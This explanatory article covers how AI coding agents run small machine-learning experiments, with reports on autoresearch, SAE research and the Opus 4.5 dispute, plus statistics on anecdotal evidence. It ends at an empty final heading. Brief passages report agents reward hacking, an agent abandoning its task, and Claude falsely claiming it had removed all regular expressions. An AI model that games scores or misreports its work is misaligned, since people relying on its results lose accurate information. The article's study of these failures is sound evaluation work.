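# Evaluating AI coding agents on real code and small machine-learning experiments

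## What a coding agent does when it runs an experiment

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write and run software. The model is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and by itself it only produces text. The program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening files, changing them and running commands, and passes the output back to the model, which then produces the next step. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. People use them for ordinary software work and for small experiments in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data.

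People disagree about how well agents run experiments. The evidence includes personal reports, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), comparisons with paid experts, and trials of people at work. Understanding any of it requires some idea of what an agent does between the instruction and the result.

### The cycle, and the software around the model

The programmer Simon Willison, who writes regularly about coding agents, defines agents this way: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the program offers to the model, such as running a command or searching the web. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison describes coding agents as agents that can both write and execute code.

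*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the loop step by step. Codex places the user's request in a longer text, the prompt, along with general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which files the model may change, and the name of the current folder. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. Codex executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a final message and control returns to the user.

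The harness, also called a scaffold, is everything in this cycle except the model. Anthropic distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, the infrastructure that assigns test tasks, records the steps and grades the results. From here on, "harness" alone means the agent harness.

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness must resend the entire conversation every time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. Providers charge for both input and output by the token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), so each step of a long conversation tends to cost more than the one before. Providers charge less for text they have processed recently, which reduces this increase. A model can also handle only a limited amount of text in one call, and this limit is called the context window. When a Codex conversation grows past a set threshold,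 the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step that Bolin calls compaction.

An agent that has been running experiments since the morning may lose the exact figures from an early run to compaction by the afternoon, unless it wrote them to a file. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) built and tested an early research agent from Stanford that kept such a file. After each step, the agent added a summary to a research log, which it could consult later.

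The harness also sets limits. A sandbox restricts which files a command can touch and whether it can reach the internet, though in Codex the sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. Willison estimates that a bare loop takes a few dozen lines of code and a good one far more work. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka cites tools, memory and context management to explain why a model can seem much more capable inside Claude Code or Codex than in a plain chat window. A coding agent's result therefore reflects the model and harness together, and might have been different with another harness.

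### One small experiment, from question to conclusion

Suppose someone wants to know whether a higher learning rate would improve a very small language model. The model reads Shakespeare one character at a time and learns to predict the next character. Training it takes about three minutes on one graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many multiplications at once. Researchers measure computing in GPU-hours, meaning one GPU working for one hour, so each training run uses about a twentieth of a GPU-hour.

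The measure of success is the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts. At each position in the text the model gives every possible next character a probability. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability it gave to the character that actually came at position *i*. Over *N* positions the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and lower is better. If the text contains 65 different characters, a model that guesses blindly gives each of them 1/65 and has a loss of ln 65, about 4.17. A loss of 1.47 corresponds to giving the right character a probability of about 0.23, on a geometric average.

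Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in thousands of small steps. In the simplest version each step is

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the learning rate is too small, training ends before the model has got very far. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can shoot up.

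The experimenter splits the text into training, validation and test data. The model learns from the training data, and the experimenter compares versions of it on the validation data, leaving the test data unused until the end. A model can memorise its training text, so a low loss on that text is weak evidence that it will do well on new text. Validation scores also become less reliable, though more slowly, because choosing the best-scoring of many versions partly selects for luck. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning models, therefore leaves the test set until exploration is over.

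The agent's instruction is to find out whether a learning rate of 0.002 gives a lower validation loss than the current 0.001, and to change nothing else. It lists the files, opens the training script and finds the line that sets the learning rate. It runs the script unchanged to get a baseline, which ends with a validation loss of 1.470. (The losses in this example are invented but realistic in size.) It then edits the line and starts a second run, which crashes because the GPU is out of memory. The agent receives the error message as ordinary output. It lists the running processes, finds that the first run never released its memory, stops that process and tries again. Three minutes later, the new run finishes with a validation loss of 1.462.

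That is an improvement of 0.008, and a careless experimenter would stop there. But a training run involves chance, in the random values the parameters start from and in the order in which the model meets the data. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. The agent repeats both settings with four more seeds:

| Seed | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.470 | 1.462 |
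| 2 | 1.478 | 1.475 |
| 3 | 1.465 | 1.469 |
| 4 | 1.474 | 1.460 |
| 5 | 1.468 | 1.474 |
| Mean | 1.471 | 1.468 |

The means differ by 0.003, while the best and worst runs within each column differ by at least 0.013. The old setting did better on two of the five seeds. So these ten training runs, which took half a GPU-hour in total, show no clear advantage for the higher rate.

A more careful agent would look at more than the final numbers. Google's guide recommends plotting the loss during training, at least for the best runs. A validation loss that starts to rise is a sign of overfitting, where the model keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on other text. A loss that is still falling at the end suggests that longer training would help and might change the ranking of the two settings. The guide also treats a best value at the edge of the tested range as suspicious. Here 0.002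 is the edge, so a run at 0.004 would be worth the little compute it takes.

The agent finishes with a message that summarises all this. An attempt is one complete try, from the instruction to the final submission, and this one contained ten completed training runs. Repeating a training run with a new seed shows how much the loss varies by chance, while repeating the whole attempt shows how much the agent's work varies. On another attempt, for example, the agent might not use more seeds. The closing message only describes the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the result is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the learning-rate experiment, the result is whether ten log files exist and contain the reported numbers.

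### Implementation and judgment

Huang and colleagues describe experimentation as a cycle of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. In the Shakespeare example, the agent did all of the running. It found the right line, changed it, diagnosed the crash, launched the runs and collected the figures. This work is implementation, which means writing, debugging and running code. The other steps involve judgment. The person chose the question and most of the design, and the agent added the extra seeds and read the table.

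*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also separates the engineering of research from the parts that an agent cannot do by improving a fixed score. Those parts include choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when an approach has failed and it is time to start over.

One reason to separate implementation from judgment is that they fail differently. Implementation mistakes are often easy to notice, as the memory crash was, but a mistake in judgment can produce a wrong answer even when the program runs perfectly. Suppose the question had been whether an eight-layer model beats a six-layer one, and the agent had trained both at a learning rate of 0.001. The best learning rate generally depends on the model's architecture, so if someone originally picked 0.001 because it suited six layers,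 the comparison would favour the six-layer model.

In the terms of Google's guide, the number of layers is the "scientific" setting, the one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. The learning rate is a "nuisance" setting. The experimenter isn't interested in its effect but must tune it separately for each number of layers to make the comparison fair. Settings held constant are "fixed", and each one adds a caveat to the conclusion. An experimenter with unlimited computing wouldn't need to fix any settings, but with half a GPU-hour, deciding which ones to fix is most of the design.

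According to the guide, the kind of question in the Shakespeare example also yields little insight, because the best learning rate for the current set-up may change when the set-up does. By that standard, the agent did a competent job on a question that wasn't very informative, and skill at running code would not have helped it recognize this.

Debugging an experiment can change its design. When the second run ran out of memory, the agent could have halved the batch size, the number of text samples the model processes in each step. This common fix would have let the run finish, but the two settings would then have differed in two ways instead of one, making the comparison much less informative. A reader who saw only the final table could not tell that this had happened.

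When an agent runs an experiment, it therefore always matters who supplied the judgment. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, each task description states the goal and how the score will work, and for most tasks a program can then grade the submission. Someone who leaves an agent to repeat the experimental cycle overnight has also chosen the goal and the score beforehand. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) describes agents as brute-force tools for problems that someone can reduce to a clear goal. If this is right, agents are most useful under these conditions. Success here is good evidence of how well an agent implements experiments, but much weaker evidence of how well it chooses a goal, because it never had to choose one.

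### Four claims that sound alike

If the experiment had gone well and somebody had published an account of it, readers might have concluded that an agent did this once, that agents do it reliably, that they do it more cheaply than a person, or that they make researchers more productive. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

A single attempt is enough to show that an agent did something once, provided that there is a full record of it, including any help from a person, and that someone has checked the outcome. Willison (2025), in *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, observes that working code proves something is possible, but an agent's failure to find a way does not prove it impossible. Likewise, one checked success refutes the claim that no agent can do a task, but one failure shows very little about what agents can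 do, since a better prompt or a larger budget might have changed the result.

Reliability takes repeated attempts at the same task, a point that *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes about agents that operate a computer. Much depends on how one counts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

- the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ;
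- the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, known as pass^k, is *p*ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, the first number is 99.97% and the second is 33%. Both describe the same agent.

Even pass^k covers only part of what people mean by reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated attempts are alike. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and safety is how much damage its failures do. The paper keeps all four separate from capability. For example, its formula for consistent outcomes scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is here the observed success rate, so an agent that always succeeds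 and one that always fails both score 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

To tell whether an agent is cheaper than a person, we have to compare what each costs for work of the same quality. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, lists three costs to account for: tokens, computing for the experiments, and human labour. Human labour is easy to forget on the agent's side. If an attempt costs $5 in tokens and computing, a researcher spends $40 worth of time checking it, and half of all attempts are good, then each good result costs $90 on average, of which $80 is the researcher's time. This assumes that the checking catches every failure.

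Measuring productivity requires comparing how much people get done with the tools to how much they or similar people get done without them, ideally with random assignment. A contest between an agent and an expert cannot provide this comparison. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that METR's cost comparison covers AI working entirely alone, while researchers typically use it as a tool. How well an agent works alone can overstate or understate how much it helps a researcher. An agent that runs experiments for a few dollars saves no time if a researcher then spends the afternoon going through its logs. An agent too erratic to work alone may still speed up someone who can quickly spot a bad run.

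## Reports of agents running experiments on their own

Most published accounts of agents running experiments are evidence for the first of these claims, that an agent did something once. METR (2026) classes them as "anecdotes about autonomous contributions". People are more likely to write up a run that went well, so these accounts are a poor guide to how often agents succeed. But they describe the work in detail, and a few include enough figures for readers to check the results.

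The best-known report concerns autoresearch, a small program that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and used to lead the Autopilot team at Tesla.

### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes the idea as giving an agent a small but real training set-up and letting it experiment overnight. The set-up is a cut-down version of nanochat, his project for training a small chat model from start to finish, and it needs only one GPU. It has three main files. Nobody edits `prepare.py`, which downloads the training text and contains the code that computes the score. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). The third file, `program.md`, contains instructions in ordinary English. The person edits only this file,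 and Karpathy expects people to improve it over time to find the instructions that lead to the fastest progress.

Before the agent starts, the person prepares the data and runs the training once by hand to make sure that it works. They then open Claude Code, Codex or another coding agent in the folder, switch off its permission prompts so that it doesn't stop to ask, and tell it to read `program.md`. The agent then repeatedly picks a change, edits `train.py` and starts a training run, which ends after exactly five minutes, not counting start-up. It uses git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, to keep the new version if the score beats the best so far and to restore the old one otherwise. At about 12 experiments an hour, the agent can run about 100 overnight.

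The score is the validation loss from the Shakespeare example in different units. This model predicts tokens instead of single characters, so its loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If the average loss is L per token and the average token is b bytes long (in plain English text, one letter takes one byte), then

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

A loss of 2.8 nats per token, with four-byte tokens, is about 1.01 bits per byte. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Dividing by the number of bytes corrects for this, so versions with different vocabularies can be compared.

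The fixed running time also allows very different changes to be compared on equal terms. A bigger model may learn more from each step but completes fewer steps in five minutes, so it wins only if the extra learning per step outweighs the lost steps. However, the winner depends on the chip, and Karpathy warns that people with different hardware cannot compare their results. A change can also help early in training and later stop helping or even do harm, and a five-minute run may be too short to show this.

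### What Karpathy's runs produced

*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces an early chart by Karpathy covering 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Two later session reports covered 89 and 126 experiments. In the longer session, the score fell 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. This means that the probability the model gave to the correct next byte rose, on a geometric average, from about 0.501 to 0.511. When a user asked whether anyone would notice the difference, Karpathy replied that the aim was better performance for the same computing and that the gains were "real and substantial".

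In *Auto-research*, the blogger adlrocha goes through the log of this 10.5-hour session. The biggest single gain came from halving the batch size, and another came from adding a ninth layer to the model. The gain that most impressed adlrocha involved the value embeddings, a table of learned numbers that the model looks up for each token. Training code usually pulls such numbers gently towards zero, a form of regularisation that limits memorising. Nobody had done this for the value embeddings in nanochat, and the agent found that it helped.

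Some of these gains were not new, because the agent had begun the session by applying the best changes from an earlier one, including the smaller batch and the ninth layer. The two sessions' improvements therefore can't be added together. Other changes from the earlier session did not work the second time, and Karpathy remarked that "these things are fragile". The changes that failed included a warmup, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first 5% of training, and seed 137, whose earlier success had been luck.

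Karpathy then ran a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer nanochat model for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy said it had caught oversights in the model's attention mechanism and regularisation that he had missed, on a project he thought he had already tuned well.

He then ran the important check, applying the changes together to a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists how long it takes, on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That means scoring above 0.2565 on CORE, which combines the results of 22 tests. The agent's changes cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by 11%.

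CORE scores vary by chance from run to run. For the previous record, Karpathy had run the same command seven times and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, three of them below the GPT-2 threshold. A single run could therefore have produced a false record or hidden a real one. He trained the agent's version five times, and its average of 0.2690 was higher than the best of the seven earlier runs. The validation score, which is less noisy, improved only from 0.71854 to 0.71808, but the new version reached it with less training. The 11% is the most trustworthy number here because Karpathy repeated the run, used a larger model than the one the agent worked on, and used a different measure from the one the agent was improving.

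Six days before the 11% improvement, people had found a change that cut the record by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mostly by switching to a different training dataset. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a user suggested this one. In the public version of autoresearch, the code that fetches the training text is in the file that nobody may edit, so an agent following the rules could not have made this change.

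### Research or tuning?

Critics quoted by Fortune compare the method to AutoML, an older family of techniques that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Several engineers went further in online discussions, saying that the agent mostly changed batch sizes, learning rates and similar settings, and that an ordinary tuning program would have found better values sooner. Such a program uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next, and it uses no tokens.

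Karpathy answered that an agent can rewrite any part of the code and learns from its earlier results. He had considered the name "autotune" and rejected it. The disagreement is about whether somebody could have listed the useful changes beforehand as settings to search. Somebody obviously could have listed the batch size. The value embeddings are a harder case, because nobody had noticed that they lacked a setting for regularisation. A tuning program could have found the right strength, but only after a person had added that setting.

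In a second round of experiments, Karpathy used the instruction file to tell the agent to look for ideas in another project devoted to fast training. The agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new components for the model, and some of them helped. The time to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Because the ideas came from other people's code and Karpathy told the agent where to look, this looks more like informed engineering than invention, but a search over fixed settings could not have done it. Finding out how much of the total gain needed a language model would require running an agent and a good tuning program on the same problem with the same GPU budget.

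### The loop in other hands

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the loop on a model for query expansion, which adds related terms to a person's search. adlrocha reports that after 37 experiments in eight hours, a model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 19% higher than the existing one, which was twice its size. That gain is much larger than the 2.8% on Karpathy's well-tuned code, which suggests that the existing model had a lot of room for improvement. adlrocha doesn't mention any repeated runs or tests on live searches.

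The starting point mattered even more when an agent worked on the code of eCLIP, an old research project. The agent's largest gain came from fixing a bug. The fix is useful to anyone who depends on the code, but the size of such a gain mainly reflects how bad the bug was.

Varun Mathur of Hyperspace AI connected 35 agents over a network, where they ran 333 experiments and shared their findings. One agent found that choosing the parameters' starting values differently cut the loss by 21%, and within hours 23 others were using the same method. According to VentureBeat, the agents rediscovered in 17 hours techniques that laboratories had taken nearly eight years to formalise. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because the agents began with a tiny two-layer model that lacked those techniques. The techniques have also been standard for years, so the training data of the language models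 behind the agents almost certainly described them.

VentureBeat also reports that a user ran the loop overnight on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. Of 35 experiments, 26 failed or crashed, and seven succeeded, mostly by making the model simpler. This one-in-five success rate was good enough because a failed experiment took only a few minutes on a machine that would otherwise have been idle.

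At the other extreme, one group gave an agent 16 GPUs, on which it ran 910 experiments in about eight hours. An agent with one GPU tries one change at a time and decides whether to keep it before trying the next. This agent tried around a dozen changes at once, which made it easier to see how they worked in combination. It reached a given score about eight times as fast as it would have with one GPU, but it used 16 times the hardware, so each improvement took roughly twice as many GPU-hours.

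Some of the 16 chips were H100s and the rest were H200s, a newer model. The agent noticed that scores were better on the H200s and, without being told to, began to screen ideas on the H100s and confirm the promising ones on the H200s. This approach is common in research, so the agent may well have picked it up from its training data. Noticing the difference was important because a faster chip completes more training steps in five minutes, so identical code gets a better score on it. An agent that overlooked this could easily have attributed an improvement to its latest change when it came from the chip.

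### Claude and the sparse autoencoders

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the most detailed of these reports, concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for studying language models. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and researchers want to know which concepts, or features, are present in it. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few active features. Nobody knows the true features in a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. The report describes work on a benchmark that avoids this problem by using artificial data with about 16,000 known features.

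The main measure is the F1 score. Precision, P, is the share of an SAE's detections that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of the features really present that it detects. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so an SAE needs both to do well. The best existing design scored 0.88. A simple classifier that had learned from the correct answers, which an SAE never sees, scored 0.97, and the researcher took this as the ceiling.

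The researcher wrote a task file, started Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and restarted it in a loop with the same one-line instruction to follow the file. In each round Claude chose an idea, programmed it, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes on one GPU, and wrote a report. By morning the F1 score was 0.95. It reached 0.97 within another day, with occasional hints from the researcher. A second measure, how closely the SAE's learned directions match the true ones, rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

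Five changes produced these gains. According to the researcher, two were Claude's own ideas, adapted from papers it found online. Two were already options in the researcher's code; Claude tried one unprompted and the other after a hint. The fifth was the researcher's idea, and Claude only implemented it. It is therefore fair to call Claude's programming autonomous throughout, but the researcher contributed some of the ideas.

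The more interesting of Claude's two ideas came from a 2010 paper that the researcher had not known. An ordinary SAE works in one pass. Leaving out some constant terms, it multiplies the input x by a table of learned weights W to get a value for every feature, h = Wx, and keeps only the largest values, a. Claude's version adds a correction. It uses a second table, D, to rebuild the input from the chosen features, and then works out what is missing:

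r = x − Da

h′ = h + 0.3 × Wr

It then keeps the largest values of h′ instead. When features overlap, the first pass can pick the wrong feature, and the remainder r carries information about the mistake. One correction worked best. With more than three corrections, the SAE got better at rebuilding its input but worse at tracking the true features.

Claude did very well at its assigned task, but it is still unknown whether its changes improve SAEs for real language models. The researcher tried the changes on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs trained on real models, and could not show a clear improvement. Claude's correction step seemed to break there at a strength of 0.3, and at lower strengths the researcher could not tell its effect from noise. A proper evaluation of one change, with several seeds and settings, can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. The researcher suspects that Claude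 fitted its methods too closely to the one artificial dataset. A reader who had set agents on the same benchmark got an F1 score of 0.989 with a different method, also without testing it on a real model. That score is above the supposed ceiling, perhaps because the ceiling was too low or because repeated attempts on a single benchmark fit its quirks.

The loop also produced a false negative. Because of a bug in one of Claude's experiments, the code for the new idea never ran, and Claude reported that the idea did not work. Claude found the bug only after the researcher suggested checking whether the code was running, and then repeated the experiment. Keep-or-revert does not protect against this kind of mistake, because a good idea with a broken implementation gets the same score as a bad idea, and the agent drops both.

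### An experiment without a score to climb

In all these cases the agent was trying to improve a number, whereas Florian Dietz used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to test a hypothesis. Claude turned his idea about language models, which he calls deliberate epistemic uncertainty, into an experiment with four conditions (two factors at two settings each). Claude also designed the procedure, wrote the code and the inputs, made 400 calls to language models and analysed the answers. The work took about a day, including about two hours of Dietz's time.

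Judging the answers required interpretation, so Claude split them among eight sub-agents. These were separate sessions that each read the experiment's design and then assessed 50 responses. Dietz thought their judgments were noticeably better than those he would have got by sending each response to a model with a short prompt. He and Claude also kept written logs and summaries that a new session could use to continue the work.

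No score would have revealed the errors in this experiment. Claude at first wrote a program to evaluate the answers, even though the agreed plan called for sub-agents. A data problem also affected 68% of the runs, and only one of the eight sub-agents flagged it, although each would have had about 34 affected responses among its 50 if they were spread evenly. Dietz spent only two hours on the experiment, a small part of the work, but the conclusion depended on him catching these errors, choosing which models to test, and challenging Claude's framing of the results.

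### Ordinary software and its tests

Many software projects come with a large set of automated tests, so programmers often have a check that experimenters lack. Willison (2026) describes how Lütke used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the software that Shopify uses to turn page templates into finished web pages. The agent made 93 commits (saved changes), and Liquid became 53% faster at reading and filling in templates. The set-up included a script that runs Liquid's test suite. The easiest way to speed up a program is to leave out something it is supposed to do, and the tests expose many such shortcuts.

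A much larger job was the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reported on the port in July 2026. A port changes nearly every line of a program but is supposed to leave its behaviour alone, so an existing test suite is unusually valuable. A test can give Bun a piece of JavaScript and compare the output with the correct answer, whichever language Bun itself is written in. Developers can therefore run the same tests on the old and new versions. If the old version passes a test and the new one fails it, the new version has a mistake, and the agent can start fixing it without waiting for a person to read the code. Developers can't use the tests to check behaviour that the tests don't cover, or to judge how easy the new code will be to maintain.

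### Where the loop works

In the successful cases, the agents got scores quickly. Karpathy's agent had a result after five minutes and the SAE agent after twenty, so each could be wrong most of the time and still make progress by morning. The agents also started with something that already worked. Karpathy has people complete one training run before the agent starts, and both Liquid and Bun were in use long before any agent changed them. A drop in the score or a newly failing test therefore points to the latest change. Finally, changes were easy to undo, so a bad idea wasted one short run and did not damage later work.

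A change can help when the agent adds it but do harm later, once other changes have altered the code around it. The company Prime Intellect found this in its runs on a public contest in fast model training. It removed the accumulated changes one by one to see which still helped. An especially thorough round of this with Claude improved the company's record further, because some of the components Claude had kept were doing harm. Agents also tend to stay close to their first success. In the SAE project, Claude kept refining the first things that worked until the researcher pushed it towards different ideas.

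An agent can also abandon the task. *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*, by the AI chip maker Cerebras, describes an agent that was left running overnight and spent 12 hours of computing on a side question. Cerebras sets up its loop so that the agent runs one experiment per call and then starts afresh, with the history kept in git and a log file. This prevents long training output from filling the context window, and a crash loses one experiment instead of the whole night's work.

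These conditions are hardest to meet when the cheap score only stands in for the real goal. In the SAE project, testing a change on real language models can cost more than $1,000. At that price, the hundred tries that Karpathy's agent makes in one night would cost over $100,000.

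## What a single report can and cannot show

A report that an agent finished a project is a measurement with a sample of one. It has a margin of error, which readers could work out if they knew how the report came about, but they usually don't know this.

### What one success rules out

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and it succeeds on its only attempt. If *p* were below 0.05, this would happen less than one time in twenty, so the success sets a lower limit of 5% on *p* at 95% one-sided confidence. Any higher rate remains possible, so the agent might always succeed or might fail nine times out of ten.

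Repeating the attempt helps a lot. If the agent succeeds on all of *n* independent attempts, the lower limit is the value of *p* for which *p*ⁿ = 0.05:

| Attempts, all successful | Lower limit for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

If a task takes a night, showing 90% reliability this way would take about a month of nightly runs without a failure. Very few people who write up personal projects do this.

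Unreported failures reduce the lower limit on the agent's success rate per attempt. If the agent needed ten attempts to produce one success, the relevant probability is pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and the lower limit drops to about 0.5%. A reader who hears only about the successful attempt will calculate 5%, which is ten times too high.

### Who tries and who writes about it

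The calculation also assumes that the person would have reported the attempt whether it succeeded or not. On social media this is rarely true. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to build an app, 2% of them succeed, and everyone who succeeds writes about it. Twenty success stories appear. Twenty stories would also appear if 100 people had tried and 20% had succeeded, or if 25 people had tried and 80% had succeeded. The number of stories is

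stories = people who tried × success rate × share of successes that people publish

and readers see only the left-hand side. They cannot recover the 2% without knowing how many people tried.

Some users report their failures, but perhaps too few to show readers the true success rate. If one in a hundred of the 980 disappointed users reports a failure, readers see 20 successes and about 10 failures. Agents then seem to succeed about two times out of three, when the true rate is one in fifty.

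When people publish only successes, even the 5% limit no longer holds. Every published story is then a success regardless of how often agents fail, so the outcome carries no information about the success rate. An accurate story still proves that an agent did the task once.

### Other missing facts

Authors often leave out more than the number of failed attempts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) compares ten well-known projects in which agents took on long tasks, and several of these show how much a missing detail can matter.

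In one project, researchers tested whether Claude Code and Codex could train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and resorted to reward hacking, which means raising the score in an unintended way. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, and the resulting network could do multi-step calculations that were not in its training data. A report of the guided attempt that left out the guidance would badly mislead readers about what the agent could do alone.

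A report's results also depend on the choice of task. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, in about a week for around $1,100. The new version covered 94% of the original's programming interface. But Next.js already had extensive tests for the agent to work against, and an existing tool called Vite provided much of the functionality. The project is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to build a program of similar size that nobody has written before.

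The ten projects cost between under $100 and tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation between cost and difficulty. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions for a processor. A failed attempt at something similar on a $20 subscription would not contradict his result.

Readers also need to know the model's version and the harness, because the result depends on both. *November Inflection* (2026) calls November 2025 an important point for AI-assisted programming and particularly credits Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that month, together with the Claude Code harness.

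Finally, somebody has to check the result. An OpenAI employee had GPT-5.3-Codex work on a design tool for 25 hours. It wrote 35,000 lines of code, but Kapoor and colleagues found no independent evaluation of the tool. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for one. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a researcher describes telling Claude to remove all regular expressions (patterns for matching text) from a program that needed a sounder method. Claude left some in but claimed to have removed them all.

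### Why one failure is also weak evidence

A single failure rules out only success rates above 95%. Ten failures in ten attempts lower that limit to 26%, but only for that model with that harness, prompt and budget. Someone else might get better results from the same model by improving the harness, prompt or budget, which is called elicitation. The agent may also have failed at something incidental to the task, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs.

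Reports of failure go out of date faster than reports of success, because a success still shows that the task is possible, while a newer model may succeed within months at a task that an older one failed. One user who found agents fun but not very useful earlier in 2025 found them extremely productive by the end of the year. Scale Labs, which publishes rankings of AI models, now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on its test of remote work, so a failure by Opus 4.5 is mainly of historical interest.

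### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

In the weeks after Opus 4.5's release, experienced programmers gave opposite accounts of it. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, reported 259 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project accepts) in thirty days, with every line written by Claude Code and Opus 4.5. Another user had Opus 4.5 build a service for saving articles to read later, including an Android app that began with one short prompt. After the first day, this user mostly accepted the agent's changes without reading them, and later had to fix or undo only a few.

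A third programmer, who was building a note-management app from scratch, wrote that the model could not work alone at all. The programmer had tried a detailed specification with a step-by-step plan and tests written in advance, then a minimal description that left the agent free. Neither worked, and the programmer had seen almost no improvement since August.

The simplest explanation is that they worked on different code. A programmer who replied to the complaint used agents for 80% to 90% of changes to a million-line program, mostly to reorganise existing code. One job was to convert about 2,000 lines of tests to a new framework, where the old tests showed exactly what the new ones had to do. The note-management app had no such example to copy. The reading service seems to count against this explanation because it also started from nothing, but most of its Android features copied ones that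 already worked in the web version. Its most complicated feature, which read articles aloud and linked the speech to the right paragraph, was the buggiest part until the user and Claude improved the design. The type of task therefore probably explains a good part of the dispute.

People also judge code by different standards. One commenter found Claude's code as correct and efficient as their own but badly organised, and typically rewrote it at half the length. The researcher in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* found that Claude tended to patch a problem instead of rethinking the design, and expected graduate students to write better code. Someone who only wants a working app could accept the same code and call the project complete.

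Tolerance for error is a separate matter because it depends on the consequences of a bug. A bug in a private reading app is a small nuisance, and the app's owner could usually fix one by describing it to the agent. The note-management app's developer wanted a foundation for more complex features and found that each failed repair left behind code that could cause further problems.

Enthusiasts tend to blame poor results on the user's lack of skill, and there is some evidence for this. Eight days after the complaint, the same programmer had no doubt that Opus 4.5 was a significant help. The model had not changed, but the programmer had learned to give it much smaller pieces of work. The programmer still thought it could not build anything complicated without close supervision, so practice had changed their opinion of its usefulness much more than their opinion of its autonomy. Explaining failures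 by lack of skill is also dangerous, because if every failure is the user's fault, no report can count against the agent.

Cherny's figures are consistent with all of this. He stated who wrote the code, which leaves open how much he specified, rejected or corrected. He was also working on a program he had created.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the same task to several people and several tasks to the same person, and have one judge assess all the results. These accounts come closest in two comparisons where one person changed only the model. The programmer with the 2,000 lines of tests had given the same job to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 cost about as much, made fewer mistakes and took a third of the time. Willison spent two days making large changes to one of his own projects with a preview of Opus 4.5. When the preview expired, he continued with Sonnet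 4.5 at the same pace. He concluded that this kind of coding was a less effective way to evaluate a new model than he had expected. The remaining work may have been easier, but without the interruption he might well have credited the new model with a speed that the old one could match.

Claims about time saved need care because developers often misjudge their own speed. The researcher with the regular expressions estimated that two weeks with agents had replaced about a month of work. But the researcher worked at least 15 hours a day during those two weeks, or about 210 hours in total. A month of eight-hour days is about 170 hours, so the agents saved working time only if the estimate assumed longer days.

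### What anecdotes are good for

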